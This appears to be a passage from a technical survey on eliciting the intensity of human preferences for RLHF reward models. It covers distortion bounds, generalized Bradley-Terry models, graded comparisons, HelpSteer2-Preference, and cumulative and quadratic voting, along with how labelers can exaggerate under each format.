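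In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF does better when labelers compare the kinds of responses that the starting model gives, a question earlier work had left open. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be, and find that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the compared responses and those of the starting model.

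$B$ measures the mismatch between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model gives it. It is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between these two frequencies. If a response appears 20 times as often in the comparisons, $B$ is at least about 3, and at 1,000 times it is at least about 6.9. In a representative case, the distortion grows in proportion to $\beta B$, apart from logarithmic factors. Without a mismatch, it grows in proportion to $\beta$, which is the best any method can achieve, up to a constant factor.

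This makes the 2025 result less worrying for a developer who collects comparisons of the model's own responses. It still matters to anyone who reuses a public dataset of other chatbots' responses, though the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The lower bound on the loss from missing intensity also still applies to every method.

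### Guarantees for groups

Average utility can be high even when one group of users gets little. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses the fact that a chatbot often has some information about its user and can respond differently to different people. If half of users value only the first of two responses and half value only the second, any fixed mix has an average utility of 0.5, while a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can achieve 1.

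The GLHF method learns from one comparison per user and matches the 2025 bound in every group at once, even when groups overlap. The developer must list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. The analysis assumes that everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$, and it covers one prompt at a time. The number of comparisons needed rises only logarithmically with the number of groups, but a small group requires a larger total sample to include enough of its members.

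The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things. Let $R$ be the average utility that members lose because the group gets its best shared mix instead of each member's own favorite. With enough data, GLHF's average utility in that group falls short of the best shared mix by at most

$$\left(\frac{L}{\ell} - 1\right) R$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 4.6, the best shared mix is worth 0.8, and members' own favorites are worth 0.85 on average. $R$ is then 0.05, so the group loses at most 0.067 and its distortion is at most about 1.09. If all members share a favorite and the model is free to give it, $R$ is zero and the distortion approaches 1. Intensity is unnecessary then because nobody has to give anything up. If members' preferences can't be inferred at all from their groups, the 2025 bound can't be improved.

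Brodkey and colleagues tested this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured distortion in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The comparisons followed each person's order exactly, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF. Serving the four coffees equally often, which requires no learning, gave 1.12, so at least one group did worse with the single mix that NLHF learned for everybody.

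In a similar test with AI-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the figures were 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Both tests used only mixes that were fairly close to even, which limits how large the differences could get. The results suggest that ordinary disagreements lead to much smaller losses than the worst cases in the proofs.

### Scores on distorted scales

Ratings record intensity, but people use scales so differently that many researchers believe only the order of the scores is reliable. The machine learning researcher John Langford tried to correct for reviewers' scoring habits as program chair of a 2012 conference and found that doing so generally did harm. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that scores contain usable information beyond their order, even if each reviewer's scale is distorted in an arbitrary and unknown way.

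In the simplest version, two reviewers each score a different one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scale can distort the papers' true values in any way, as long as the same reviewer would give a better paper a higher score. Neither reviewer scores both papers, so neither can rank them, and someone who ignores the scores can only guess which paper is better and be right half the time.

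When two reviewers each score a different paper, picking the paper with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing. Suppose the papers' true values lie between 0 and 1, and one reviewer reports the true value while the other adds 1 to it. The second reviewer's paper always gets the higher score, but it is the better paper only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that every rule that doesn't use randomness fails to beat guessing in some case like this.

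Their solution is to pick the paper with the higher score most of the time, and to do so more often when the gap is larger. If the scores differ by $d$, the rule picks the higher one with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{1 + d}\right)$$

Suppose the papers are worth 0.9 and 0.4. If the generous reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1.9 and 0.4, and the rule is right 80% of the time. If the generous reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.9 and 1.4, and the rule is right 33% of the time. The average is about 57%, which is better than guessing.

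The same thing happens with any pair of scales. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the better paper's lead under the two possible assignments, with a negative number if it trails. If the reviewers' scales are $f_1$ and $f_2$ and the papers are worth $a$ and $b$, with $a$ larger, then

$$D_1 + D_2 = [f_1(a) - f_1(b)] + [f_2(a) - f_2(b)]$$

Both brackets are positive because each reviewer would score the better paper higher. So if the better paper trails under one assignment, it leads by a larger margin under the other. The rule gives more weight to larger gaps, so it is right more than half the time overall.

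The method extends to rankings. If each reviewer scores two of many papers, an algorithm can start from an order that fits all their comparisons, then use the scores to decide the order of neighboring papers that the comparisons leave undecided. When every true ranking is equally likely, this beats any method that uses only order. With two papers and any number of reviewers who each score one, pairing up the reviewers, applying the random rule to each pair and taking a majority vote is guaranteed to beat guessing, but comparing the papers' mean or median scores is not.

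The advantage can be tiny. When one of the two reviewers in a simulation added a point, Wang and Shah's rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers were accurate, it made about 25% fewer, but trusting the higher score would have eliminated errors altogether. A developer with good reason to think that labelers use similar scales would do better to compare their scores directly.

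Wang and Shah's assumptions allow some kinds of exaggeration. A reviewer who stretches every difference tenfold still gives better papers higher scores, so the guarantee holds. A reviewer who uses only the top and bottom grades gives some papers of different quality the same score, so one of the brackets may be zero. The rule may then do no better than guessing, though it never does worse.

A strategic reviewer who reverses the order breaks the guarantee. If one reviewer is honest and the other wants the worse paper to win, the strategic reviewer would give the worse paper 1 and the better paper 0. When the honest reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and its rival scores 1, and the rule picks the better paper about 45% of the time. When the strategic reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0 and its rival scores 0.4, and the rule picks the better paper about 36% of the time. The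 average is about 41%, worse than the 50% from ignoring the scores and choosing at random. The strategic reviewer has reason to use extreme scores, because a larger gap makes the rule more likely to pick the paper with the higher score.

Honest labelers can also violate the assumption. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks because people who spend little time on each item may give scores that don't match their own rankings. The mismatches between ratings and rankings in *PRISM-X* suggest that this can happen even when people have little to gain from misreporting.

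## Comparisons that ask how much better

To record some of the intensity of a preference, a developer can ask a labeler whether the better of two responses is slightly or much better. This graded comparison leaves more room for exaggeration than a plain comparison, which leaves none, but less than a stated payment, which a labeler can overstate without limit. How much a labeler gains by overstating depends on the strongest answer the form allows and on how training uses that answer.

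### Turning stated strengths into scores

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, describe a family of models that covers many such forms. Let $r$ be the strength a labeler states, positive if they prefer A and negative if they prefer B, and let $g$ be A's score minus B's. The probability of each answer is then

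$$p(r \mid g) \propto f(r)\,e^{rg}$$

The function $f$, called the root law, describes how people answer when two options are equally good. It is the only part of the formula a developer has to choose. When A is better, the factor $e^{rg}$ shifts probability toward answers that favor A.

Suppose the form offers five answers, scored −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and labelers choose each equally often when two options are equally good. If A leads by 1, a labeler says A is much better 43% of the time, slightly better 26%, equal to B 16%, and worse than B 15%. The average strength is 0.45 in A's favor.

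To find the scores $s_a$, training minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left(\Phi(g) - r\,g\right) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_a s_a^2$$

Here $\Phi(g)$ is the logarithm of the average of $e^{rg}$ under the root law. The last term is a Gaussian prior, which pulls every score toward zero, more strongly when $\sigma^2$ is small. The slope of $\Phi$ at $g$ equals the average strength the model predicts for that gap. Each comparison therefore pushes the gap by the stated strength minus the predicted strength.

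| Root law | Answers allowed | $\Phi(g)$ | Predicted strength at a gap of 1 | At a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | −1 or 1 | $\ln \cosh g$ | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| $K$ levels (here 21) | Evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | $\ln \frac{\sinh(Kg/(K-1))}{K \sinh(g/(K-1))}$ | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Uniform | Anything from −1 to 1 | $\ln \frac{\sinh g}{g}$ | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian | Any number | $g^2/2$ | 1 | 3 |

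The binary case is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with scores on half the usual scale. In the Gaussian case, the loss for each pair is the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(g-r)^2$, apart from a constant.

### A limit on what one comparison can do

Let $r_{\max}$ be the strongest answer the form allows. Fageot and colleagues prove that adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the scores by at most

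$$4\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}\,\sigma^2$$

This is the total movement of all the scores together, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared changes.

The proof has two steps. First, a comparison of A and B affects the slope of the loss only in the directions of those two scores. Stated and predicted strengths both lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, so one comparison changes each of the two slopes by at most $2r_{\max}$, which makes $2\sqrt{2}\,r_{\max}$ for both together. Second, the prior makes the loss curve upward everywhere, by at least $1/\sigma^2$. A point where the slope has size $G$ can therefore be no further than $2\sigma^2 G$ from the minimum. Multiplying the two gives the bound. (The second step is generous, since the distance is in fact at most $\sigma^2 G$, which would halve the bound.)

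Suppose two answers have one comparison between them, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a uniform root law. A reported strength of 0.1 creates a gap of 0.12, and the maximum report of 1 creates the largest possible gap, about 1.25. In the Gaussian case, the gap is two thirds of the reported strength, so a report of 1 gives 0.67 and a report of 100 gives 67. This gap has no upper bound because $r_{\max}$ is infinite.

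This protection was meant mainly for accidents such as misclicks, which are common online. It is weaker against a determined labeler because it applies to each comparison separately. A labeler who submits a hundred comparisons can move the scores up to a hundred times as far as one comparison could. A developer can tighten the bound by lowering $\sigma^2$, but this also shrinks the effect of honest comparisons.

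The bound also assumes that each option has its own score, with its own pull toward zero, so it doesn't apply directly to a reward model, where answers share parameters.

### Why overstating still pays

Fageot and colleagues also prove that all models in the family are monotone, meaning that if a labeler states a stronger preference for A over B and nothing else changes, A's score always rises. They present this as a virtue because an option always benefits from winning by a larger margin. But it also means that a labeler who wants A to score as high as possible should always give the strongest answer on the form. The limit on $r_{\max}$ caps the gain from exaggerating but doesn't eliminate it.

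Suppose the five labelers in the running example compare A and B on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for a ten-point difference in their grades. The three who slightly prefer A each report 0.1, and the two who strongly prefer B each report −0.4. If the prior is weak, every model in the family fits a gap between A and B that makes the predicted strength equal the average report. The average is −0.1, so B wins. If one of A's supporters reports 1 instead of 0.1, the average becomes 0.08 and A wins.

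So one exaggerator can reverse the result, as with ratings. Changing the root law doesn't help, because it affects the size of the gap but not which answer is ahead. If all five labelers exaggerate, the average is 0.2, the same as a three-to-two majority gives in a plain comparison.

In a graded comparison, an honest report that A is better than B can lower A's score, whereas a vote for A in a plain comparison always raises it. If A already leads B by 3 under the uniform root law, the model predicts a strength of 0.67. A labeler who honestly reports that A is better by 0.3 then lowers A's score, because the report is weaker than predicted. A supporter who knows that A is far ahead therefore has a reason to overstate, just to avoid hurting A.

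The 2023 proof covers one comparison per pair. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to repeated comparisons, but also shows that it can fail when options share parameters. Suppose a model scores answers by multiplying their number of headings by a weight. A has one heading and B has two. A labeler who prefers A lowers the weight, say from 1 to 0.8. A's score falls from 1 to 0.8 and B's from 2 to 1.6, so A is now closer to B. But a third answer, which has no headings and scores 0.9 for other reasons, now outscores A.

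They warn that results like this may lead people to report tactically instead of honestly. As a remedy, they identify models that share parameters but are still monotone, meaning that raising the stated strength of an existing preference, even by exaggerating it, never lowers the preferred option's score. One such model scores a video by adding its channel's score to the video's own score.

Neural networks have a weaker version of the property. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* proves that slightly raising the stated strength of a preference can't lower the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, provided that training has settled at a well-defined minimum. The preferred answer's own score may still fall. In experiments with plain comparisons on six Llama models, a training step sometimes lowered the winning response's score. A labeler who only wants A to beat B therefore has a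 dependable reason to exaggerate, but one who wants A to beat every other answer can't be sure that exaggerating will work.

### Tournesol's 21 levels

Tournesol is a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones a recommendation system should promote. Its founding paper, *Tournesol* (2021), describes a slider from 0 to 100, on which 50 means the two videos deserve similar scores. The founders chose comparisons over separate ratings because they believed people's judgments would be more reliable that way.

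By 2023 the platform offered 21 levels instead. In simulations with 500 options, Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues found that the error in the fitted scores fell as the number of levels rose, approaching the error of a continuous scale. They describe 21 as a compromise between precision and a manageable number of choices. The simulated users answered as the model assumes, so the simulations measure the benefit of more levels only when nobody exaggerates.

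A finer scale also lets users exaggerate more. With 21 evenly spaced levels, the strongest preference a user can report is ten times the weakest, so a user who barely prefers one video can overstate that preference tenfold.

According to a revised version of *Solidago* (2022), which describes Tournesol's scoring software, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. That is about 19 comparisons per user, few enough for a single misclick to matter. Tournesol first computes scores for each user and then combines them. The bound limits how far one comparison can move the scores of the user who made it, but a user's influence over everyone else depends on how the scores are combined.

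### Stated payments have no ceiling

Whitfill and Slocum propose training on stated payments with squared error. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* points out that this training has the form of the Gaussian case. It therefore has no bound either. A labeler who types 1,000 instead of 10 moves the target for that pair by 990.

Dividing by each labeler's standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do, stops a labeler from gaining by inflating every amount. But a labeler can still concentrate on a few pairs. Suppose someone judges $N$ pairs, states an amount $w$ for $k$ of them and zero for the rest. If $p = k/N$, the standard deviation is $w\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and each chosen pair has a rescaled amount of

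$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The amount $w$ has canceled out, so the rescaled amount depends on how few pairs the labeler chooses, not on how much they claim to be willing to pay. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers made about 5,000 judgments each. A labeler who put everything on 50 pairs would give each a rescaled amount of about 10, and one who put everything on a single pair would give it about 71.

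Concentrating may be sincere, if a labeler cares about medical errors and very little else. It also means giving up influence over the direction and size of every other gap, but a labeler who wants to change how a model answers one political question would gladly accept that. Each pair in Whitfill and Slocum's training data had only one labeler, so no one else's amount would have diluted an extreme one.

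A developer can restore a limit by capping the amounts, but a cap also cuts off honest differences. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a medical fix worth 100 competes with two improvements worth 0.2 each. On a form with three strengths, worth 1, 2 and 3, the medical fix would count as 3 and each improvement as 1, so the medical fix would still win by 3 to 2. If the rival model made four such improvements, it would win by 4 to 3, although they are worth only 0.8 in total.

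### How much strength labels helped in HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the best direct comparison of these formats among the works discussed here. Annotators rated two responses from 1 to 5, then said which was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

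Three to five annotators judged most pairs. As with the *HelpSteer2* ratings, the researchers kept the three most similar answers and dropped the 10% of pairs on which these still differed by more than two points. They then averaged the three, rounded to a whole number and dropped the 22% of pairs that came to zero. This raised the annotators' agreement from 0.49 to 0.88 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect.

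These rules leave an annotator little to gain by exaggerating. The scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, so annotators who disagree about the winner are within two points of each other only if they all answered −1 or 1. The average of their three answers then rounds to zero, and the pair is dropped. In every remaining pair, the annotators whose answers count agree on which response is better. An exaggerator therefore can't reverse the winner, but can still inflate the strength of the preference. If two annotators say "slightly better" and the third says "much better", the average is 1.67, which rounds to 2. The drawback is that the reward model never learns from pairs on which people disagree about the winner.

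The team tried three ways of training on the comparisons. With $m$ as the strength, from 1 to 3, the losses are:

- Plain: $-\ln \sigma(g)$
- Margin: $-\ln \sigma(g - m)$
- Scaled: $-m \ln \sigma(g)$

The margin loss favors a wider reward gap when the preference is stronger, and the scaled loss is equivalent to repeating the comparison $m$ times. Both limit the effect of exaggeration, because the gradient that one comparison puts on the gap never exceeds 1 in size under the margin loss or 3 under the scaled loss. Neither penalizes a labeler who honestly says "slightly better" about an answer that is already far ahead, because every vote for an answer widens its lead.

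The scaled loss would also have made the running example harder to manipulate. If the three who prefer A say "slightly better" and the two who prefer B say "much better", B wins by 6 to 3. One exaggerator narrows this to 6 to 5, and two make A win by 7 to 6. One exaggerator was enough on the scale with a maximum of 1 because the strongest report there was ten times the honest one, while here it is three times. A scale with fewer levels and strengths closer together gives exaggerators less to gain, but it also records less about how much people care.

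The researchers tested each reward model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that ask a model to pick the better of two responses. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The models trained on comparisons scored as follows, depending on whether they started from the ratings model:

| Loss | Comparisons only | Ratings, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
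| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Strength labels raised the score by about one point with the scaled loss but gave no gain over comparisons alone with the margin loss, so their benefit depends on how training uses them. Ratings did about as well as scaled comparisons, and combining the two did best. Extrapolating from the ratings model to the combined one brought the score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard on October 1, 2024.

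These are small differences between models that already got more than nine in ten tasks right. They mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues used DPO to train language models directly on the comparisons. On Arena Hard, a test of responses to difficult prompts, the plain version scored 52.8 and the scaled version 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly three points.

The stated strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, which may explain why combining the formats helped. The annotators had no evident stake in the result, so the experiment measures the value of strength labels given in good faith.

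### Strength as a share of people who agree

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give "slightly better" a different meaning. They suggest telling labelers that it means 75% of people would prefer that response. If $z$ is the share a labeler reports for A, training minimizes

$$-z \ln \sigma(g) - (1-z) \ln(1 - \sigma(g))$$

The push on the gap is $z - \sigma(g)$, which never exceeds 1. A label of 0.75 moves the gap toward $\ln 3$ (about 1.1), while a label of 1 keeps increasing it without limit. As in Fageot and colleagues' models, "slightly better" therefore lowers the score of an answer that is already ahead by more than 1.1.

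The paper proves that finer labels make a reward model less prone to fitting noise, as long as the labels are right on average. To test this, Liu and colleagues took about 80,000 response pairs and used a strong reward model to calculate the probability that each response was better. They then rounded these probabilities at random to two, three or five levels, without changing the average, and trained two small models on each version. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench:

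| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level, a tie. Going from three levels to five added less than a point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On new pairs from the same dataset as the training data, all four kinds of label gave nearly the same accuracy. A reward model supplied the labels, so they don't reflect the errors and habits of human labelers.

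Exaggeration can violate the assumption that labels are right on average, but only if some people exaggerate more than others. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. If they all report 1 and everyone else reports 0, the average is still 0.6, and the labels have become plain votes. If A's supporters report 1 while the rest candidly report 0.6, the average rises to 0.84.

A developer could check for this by comparing the label with other labelers' choices. When a labeler reports 75%, about three quarters of the others should choose the same response. But such a label, like the consistency of choices in the Bradley-Terry model, measures agreement rather than how much the difference matters.

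Asking labelers how strong their preferences are and then discarding some of the answers can make their incentives worse. Liu and colleagues report that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 asked annotators to rate the preferred response as marginally better, slightly better, better or significantly better. The team then treated the top two ratings as the same and dropped comparisons with the other two from training. Under that rule, a labeler who honestly answers "slightly better" has no influence on training, but could gain full influence by overstating the answer as "better".

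## Budgeted scores and quadratic costs

A labeler can answer "much better" instead of "slightly better" without giving anything up. If a developer sets a fixed budget, extra emphasis on one item leaves less for the others. Whether that discourages exaggeration depends on how much of the budget each point of a score uses and which items share the budget.

### Ten points to divide

Suppose each of the five labelers in the running example has 10 points to divide between A and B. The three who slightly prefer A grade A 6 and B 5, so an honest split in the same proportion gives A about 5.5 points and B about 4.5. The two who strongly prefer B give A 3 points and B 7. B wins 27.6 to 22.4.

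If one of A's three supporters puts all 10 points on A, A wins by 26.9 to 23.1. If all five labelers put everything on their favorite, the result is 30 to 20, which is a majority vote again. A's supporters want to take points away from B, so the budget doesn't discourage them from exaggerating.

Voting theorists call scoring with a fixed total of points cumulative voting. In a large election without a fixed total, the best evaluative ballot gives the top grade to every option with a positive $g_i$, the coefficient that reflects a voter's values and the likely ties. With a fixed total, giving a point to one option leaves one fewer for the others, so the best ballot puts every point on the option with the highest $g_i$. Adding a third answer to score does little to prevent this exaggeration.

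The equivalence theorem in *Preference intensity representation* also implies that cumulative voting is strategically equivalent to plurality voting in large electorates. The only extremal ballots in cumulative voting put all the points on one option, so they are plurality ballots multiplied by a constant. With two points to allocate, for example, the ballot (1, 1, 0) isn't extremal because it is the midpoint of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0).

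This makes cumulative voting less informative than evaluative voting. Suppose again that a voter values three options at 10, 6 and 0. If all ties are equally likely, the coefficients are proportional to 14, 2 and −16. The voter would give the top grade to both of the first two options on an evaluative ballot, but would give every point to the favorite on a cumulative ballot. If a tie between the middle option and the worst is ten times as likely as any other, the coefficients become 14, 56 and −70, and the cumulative voter gives every point to the middle option instead. When everyone expects the same two front-runners, an option that all voters like can end up with no points.

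People seem to like dividing points among options. In a survey for *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), respondents tried cumulative and ranked voting on a platform that lets residents choose public projects. They rated cumulative voting 7.63 out of 10 for how well it expressed their preferences, compared with 6.06 for ranked voting, and 75% preferred cumulative voting. But respondents can like a ballot because it lets them express nuance, even if a strategic voter would never use it that way.

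### Why a quadratic cost works differently

When a budget covers several separate questions, casting more votes on one leaves fewer for the others. Let $u_i$ be how much a labeler cares about question $i$, $v_i$ the number of votes they cast on it, and $p_i$ how much each vote raises the chance of getting the answer they want. Their expected gain is $\sum_i p_i u_i v_i$. If every vote costs one point, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the question with the largest $p_i u_i$. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which budgets of this kind narrowed people's answers to one or two issues.

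Under quadratic voting, $v$ votes on a question cost $v^2$ credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The labeler now maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i u_i v_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i v_i^2 \le C$$

where $C$ is the budget. A small increase in $v_i$ brings a gain of $p_i u_i$ per vote and costs $2v_i$ credits per vote. If a credit brought more on one question than on another, the labeler would do better to move it there, so at the best plan $p_i u_i / 2v_i$ is the same for every question. The votes are then proportional to $p_i u_i$:

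$$v_i = \sqrt{C}\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j u_j)^2}}$$

Suppose a labeler has 100 credits and values a medical question at 9 and a style question at 3, and votes are equally likely to affect the outcome on both. The best plan is to cast about 9.5 votes on the medical question and 3.2 on the style question, which cost 90 and 10 credits. With a linear budget of 10 votes, the best plan would be to cast all 10 on the medical question. The labeler can still spend all 100 credits on the medical question under quadratic costs, but this adds only half a vote there and gives up all 3.2 votes on style.

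Other cost formulas distort the proportions. If $v$ votes cost $v^3$ credits, the labeler casts only 1.7 times as many votes on the medical question, although it matters three times as much. If they cost $v^{1.5}$, the labeler casts nine times as many. Lalley and Weyl (2014) point out in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic cost has a linear derivative, which keeps votes proportional to values.

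The same reasoning applies to several answers to one prompt if labelers can also cast negative votes. The best number of votes for each answer is then proportional to $g_i$. For the voter with values of 10, 6 and 0 who considers all ties equally likely, 100 credits buy 6.6, 0.9 and −7.5 votes. The gaps between these vote counts have a ratio of 4 to 6, as do the gaps between the voter's values. So a labeler who knows nothing about the other labelers does best by reporting honest proportions, unlike under evaluative voting.

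Whitfill and Slocum rescaled payments by dividing them by the standard deviation. This fixes a sum of squares, as a quadratic budget does, so the rescaled payments were already close to a quadratic budget, although the labelers didn't see a budget while they worked.

When the budget covers a single question with two answers, the quadratic cost does not make votes reflect intensity. Every labeler who prefers A casts 7.1 votes for A and −7.1 for B, however weak the preference, so A wins the running example by three to two. This agrees with the proof by Ehlers and colleagues that a strategyproof rule for two options must ignore intensity.

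Suppose instead that A versus B shares a budget with another comparison, D versus E. The three who prefer A care 1 about A versus B and 4 about D versus E, while the two who prefer B care 4 about A versus B and 1 about D versus E. On A versus B, each of the three casts 2.4 votes and each of the two casts 9.7, so B wins by 19.4 to 7.3. If one of A's supporters exaggerates by spending their whole budget on A, B still wins by 19.4 to 14.9, and that supporter gives up 9.7 votes on D versus E, which they care about more.

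### Paying with money or with credits

Lalley and Weyl study a version in which people buy votes with money and choose between two options. If an extra vote is equally likely to change the outcome whoever buys it, people buy votes in proportion to how much the outcome is worth to them. In the running example, getting their preferred option instead of the other is worth $1 to each of A's three supporters and $4 to each of B's two, so B wins with votes in a ratio of eight to three. A supporter of A who bought ten times as many votes as planned would pay a hundred times as much.

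Lalley and Weyl prove that the assumption about equal chances, though false in general, is nearly true for most voters in a large electorate, and that the expected loss of total value approaches zero as the electorate grows. If opinion is evenly balanced on average, everyone buys votes nearly in proportion to their values, and each person buys half as many when the electorate is 16 times as large.

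If one side is ahead on average, people buy even fewer votes, and the total stays close to a constant however many people take part. Someone on the losing side with an extreme preference may then find it worth buying enough votes to reverse the result alone. In the cases where such extremists arise, the chance that the electorate contains one is inversely proportional to its size. They therefore do little damage on average in a large electorate, but this does not protect a panel of five labelers.

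Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that real voters would behave like this. They expect social and psychological forces to determine most votes, because the equilibrium requires such refined calculations.

Labelers would normally spend credits that have no use outside the task. This avoids giving rich people more votes, but it also means the votes can't show whether one labeler cares more than another. If two labelers each care three times as much about a medical question as about a style question, they cast the same votes, even if one cares deeply about both and the other only slightly. A budget therefore measures which questions matter most to each labeler, and treats all labelers as if they cared equally overall.

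### What labelers can still manipulate

A labeler's best votes depend on $p_i$ as well as $u_i$. If the labeler who values a medical question at 9 and a style question at 3 believes that the vote on style is five times as likely to be close, the products $p_i u_i$ are in the ratio 9 to 15. The labeler then casts 5.1 votes on the medical question and 8.6 on style. A developer who read those votes as intensities would wrongly conclude that style mattered more to the labeler. This problem is a bigger danger on public platforms that display running totals, because labelers who work alone have little idea which questions are close.

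Quadratic costs also create an incentive to split credits among several accounts. One account with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on a question, but four accounts with 25 credits each can buy 5 votes apiece, or 20 in all. If every new account comes with its own 100 credits, four accounts can buy 40. Under a linear budget, dividing the same points among several accounts gains nothing.

People can get the same advantage by trading votes. Suppose one labeler cares only about medicine and another only about style. Acting alone, each can cast 10 votes on their own question. If each agrees to spend half their credits on the other's question, both questions get 14.1 votes in the direction the pair wants.

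In the example with two comparisons, a coordinated majority can win both, as it would without a budget. If A's three supporters each spend 50 credits on A versus B and 50 on D versus E, they cast 21.2 votes on each comparison, while B's two supporters can cast at most 20 on either. If the budget covered three comparisons, the majority could put only 17.3 votes on each, and the minority could win the one it cared about most.

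Whoever groups the questions into batches can also affect the result. A labeler who cares equally about four medical questions can cast 5 votes on each if they share one budget. If each question is in a separate batch with its own budget and the other questions are trivial, the labeler can cast nearly 10 on each. Someone who wanted to weaken the influence of medical opinion could put all the medical questions in one batch. Liu, Guo and Conitzer showed that someone can steer a model by choosing who judges which questions, even when the judgments are honest. Budgets add a way to steer it without changing those assignments. Forming the batches at random would remove most of this control.

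### Quotas on strong answers

A developer can also limit how often labelers give each answer. In 2007, the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a general result about such quotas. Their rule requires each person's reports across many similar decisions to match the known frequency of each kind of preference. If strong preferences occur in a fifth of cases, everyone must report a strong preference in a fifth of their answers.

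Suppose a labeler compares 100 pairs and has to say "much better" exactly 20 times. Using that answer on a trivial pair means withholding it from a pair they care about. If all the pairs look equally likely to be close, the best plan is to save "much better" for the 20 strongest preferences.

The quota forces some honest labelers to misreport. Someone with 24 strong preferences has to understate four of them, and someone with 16 has to overstate four others. But if strong preferences occur independently, a typical mismatch is about 4 answers in 100 but 40 in 10,000, a tenth of the share. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that as the number of linked decisions grows, the outcome approaches the one that honest reports would produce.

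The theorem assumes that a person's values on different decisions are independent, that they add up, and that the designer knows how often each value occurs. The last assumption is unlikely to hold exactly for labelers. A labeler who gets only close pairs must still mark a fifth of them "much better", and one who really has more strong preferences than others can't report them all. As with credits, the quota protects comparisons within one labeler's answers by giving up comparisons between labelers.

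### Experiments with credits and ordinary scales

Quarfoot and colleagues compared quadratic voting with Likert scales, which offer a range of options from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". They randomly assigned US registered voters to three groups, all of which judged the same ten policy proposals. One group of 1,095 used a seven-point Likert scale, another of 1,048 used quadratic voting with 100 credits, and a third of 1,055 used both, starting with the Likert scale.

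On the Likert scale, 42% of answers were at one of the two ends, and the distributions were often lopsided or had several peaks. The quadratic votes were closer to a bell curve. Quarfoot and colleagues call this moderation, but the budget forces much of it. Three votes on each of ten proposals cost 90 credits, and four on each would cost 160, so nobody could cast extreme votes on every proposal. The bell curve is therefore weak evidence that people's opinions were moderate.

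The people who used both formats provide better evidence. On the Likert scale, 13.1% gave the strongest possible answer to at least eight of the ten proposals, but with credits, only 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many. Quarfoot and colleagues also asked which issues people wanted more information about in order to take action. About the same share of a proposal's strong supporters asked for information in both formats (42% to 43%). But the credits separated people whom the Likert scale had put in one category, and those who cast four or more votes were more likely to ask than those who cast three.

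Voting with credits took more effort than using the Likert scale. People spent 132 seconds on it instead of 102, and revised their answers about five times instead of once. They rated the experience slightly lower, at 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5. They also gave surprisingly few zeros, perhaps because they spent leftover credits on proposals they felt neutral about. If so, a reward model trained on those votes would learn preferences the labelers didn't have.

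A larger experiment checked answers against behavior that took money or effort. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) assigned 3,551 people from a representative US panel to one of three formats covering the same ten policy issues: a Likert scale, a Likert scale followed by a question about personal importance, or a budget of 100 credits. Respondents then decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would donate, if they won, to groups on either side of the gun control and immigration debates. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered again and could write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

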